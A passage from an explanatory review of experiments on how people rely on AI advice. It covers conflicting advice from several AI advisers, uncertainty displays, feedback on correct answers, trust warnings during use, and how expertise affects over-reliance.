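Disagreement can also make people reject good advice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave 348 Japanese-speaking crowdworkers advice from one, three or five AI systems, each of which was right 70 percent of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They were more accurate with three advisers than with one on the income and dating tasks, and five gave no further benefit.

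On the income task, participants who began with the right answer and then faced a wrong majority kept their answer 21 percent of the time when all three advisers agreed and 60 percent when one dissented. Participants who began with a wrong answer switched to a correct majority 90 percent of the time when the advisers agreed and 46 percent when one dissented. A dissenting adviser therefore made people less likely to follow both bad and good advice. The researchers didn't control when the advisers disagreed, so the cases with a dissenter may also have been harder.

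### Numbers, colors and words for uncertainty

A system can also try to flag its own doubtful answers. *U-Lens* (2026) divides ways of expressing uncertainty into numbers (such as confidence scores), graphics and words. Any of these could alert people to a fluent but false answer, provided the system is less certain when it is wrong.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of displaying an AI's uncertainty with 192 people, who each answered eight hard medical questions. The AI's advice was wrong on half of them. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole response, another saw a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw red shading behind the most uncertain words. A comparison group saw none of these.

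The shading made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays didn't change agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also searched the web and opened links less often, possibly because they relied on the scores instead of checking for themselves. No display reliably improved accuracy.

The displays might have worked better with a more reliable signal. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods of estimating uncertainty, which often give high confidence to wrong answers. The shading also reflected the model's confidence in each word rather than the likelihood that a claim was true. For example, a model may split its probability between "big" and "large" but give a high probability to the date of a treaty that never existed.

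The way a system expresses uncertainty also affects how much people rely on it. Villavicencio and colleagues cite earlier research in which "I'm not sure, but" reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. If *Perceived AGI* is right that admitting doubt makes a chatbot seem more like it has a mind, the same phrase could strengthen that impression while making people less likely to follow the system's answers.

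### Practice with feedback

People might learn more from finding out which answers were right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 hard questions, on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group.

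When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the one that was always wrong 48 percent. They generally relied heavily on the assistant at first, and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong. Feedback therefore did more to correct overtrust than to build trust in a good assistant.

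Feedback on a short run of successes can also mislead. After four conversations in which the assistant was right, people in the first experiment had learned that it was good but not where it might fail, and it could still persuade them of a false answer in the fifth.

Learning that an assistant is always wrong is also much easier than learning where a jagged system succeeds and fails. Most participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-round experiment learned where an AI was better than people, especially when it appeared as a black box, but they faced only two kinds of problem.

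The main difficulty with feedback is that someone has to know the right answers. An organization could use old cases whose outcomes it knows, just as it could plant errors to measure how many its reviewers catch.

### Warnings during use

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a testbed that tracks trust while people work. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. They accepted or rejected each response and gave ratings, which the program used to estimate their trust. The program compared this estimate with one of the chatbot's trustworthiness and, if trust was too high, showed a warning to check the output.

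The warning alone left estimated trust unchanged on 21 of 26 such steps. Estimated trust also didn't change after 16 of the 25 times observers secretly introduced flaws. People with a background in the subject missed or ignored flaws about as readily as people without one. These figures come from a small trial of a prototype with no comparison group, so they can't show what the warnings caused.

The testbed also shows a problem with using a single overall score. Its estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness began at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general test of knowledge, so the program classified every participant as trusting too little before the chatbot had started the task.

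In the one session that Ding and colleagues trace in detail, the program called for action on 7 of 10 steps. People may stop reading warnings that appear this often, though the researchers didn't measure this.

### People with expertise

None of these experiments tested people who oversee AI systems for a living. The nearest comparison is *AI Knows Best?* (2025), in which tutors and online participants made tutoring decisions with AI advice. Knowing the work helped only a little. When wrong advice appeared as a simple label, the tutors' rate of over-reliance was 66 percent, compared with 75.5 percent for the online participants.

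Expertise can also make people too dismissive. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams in a question-answering contest missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from correct AI advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases they had initially got right. A team's skill at answering questions didn't predict its skill at using AI. One strong team relied on the AI too little and might have done better with a record of the subjects where the AI outperformed it. A weak team that relied on the AI too much needed help spotting wrong answers.
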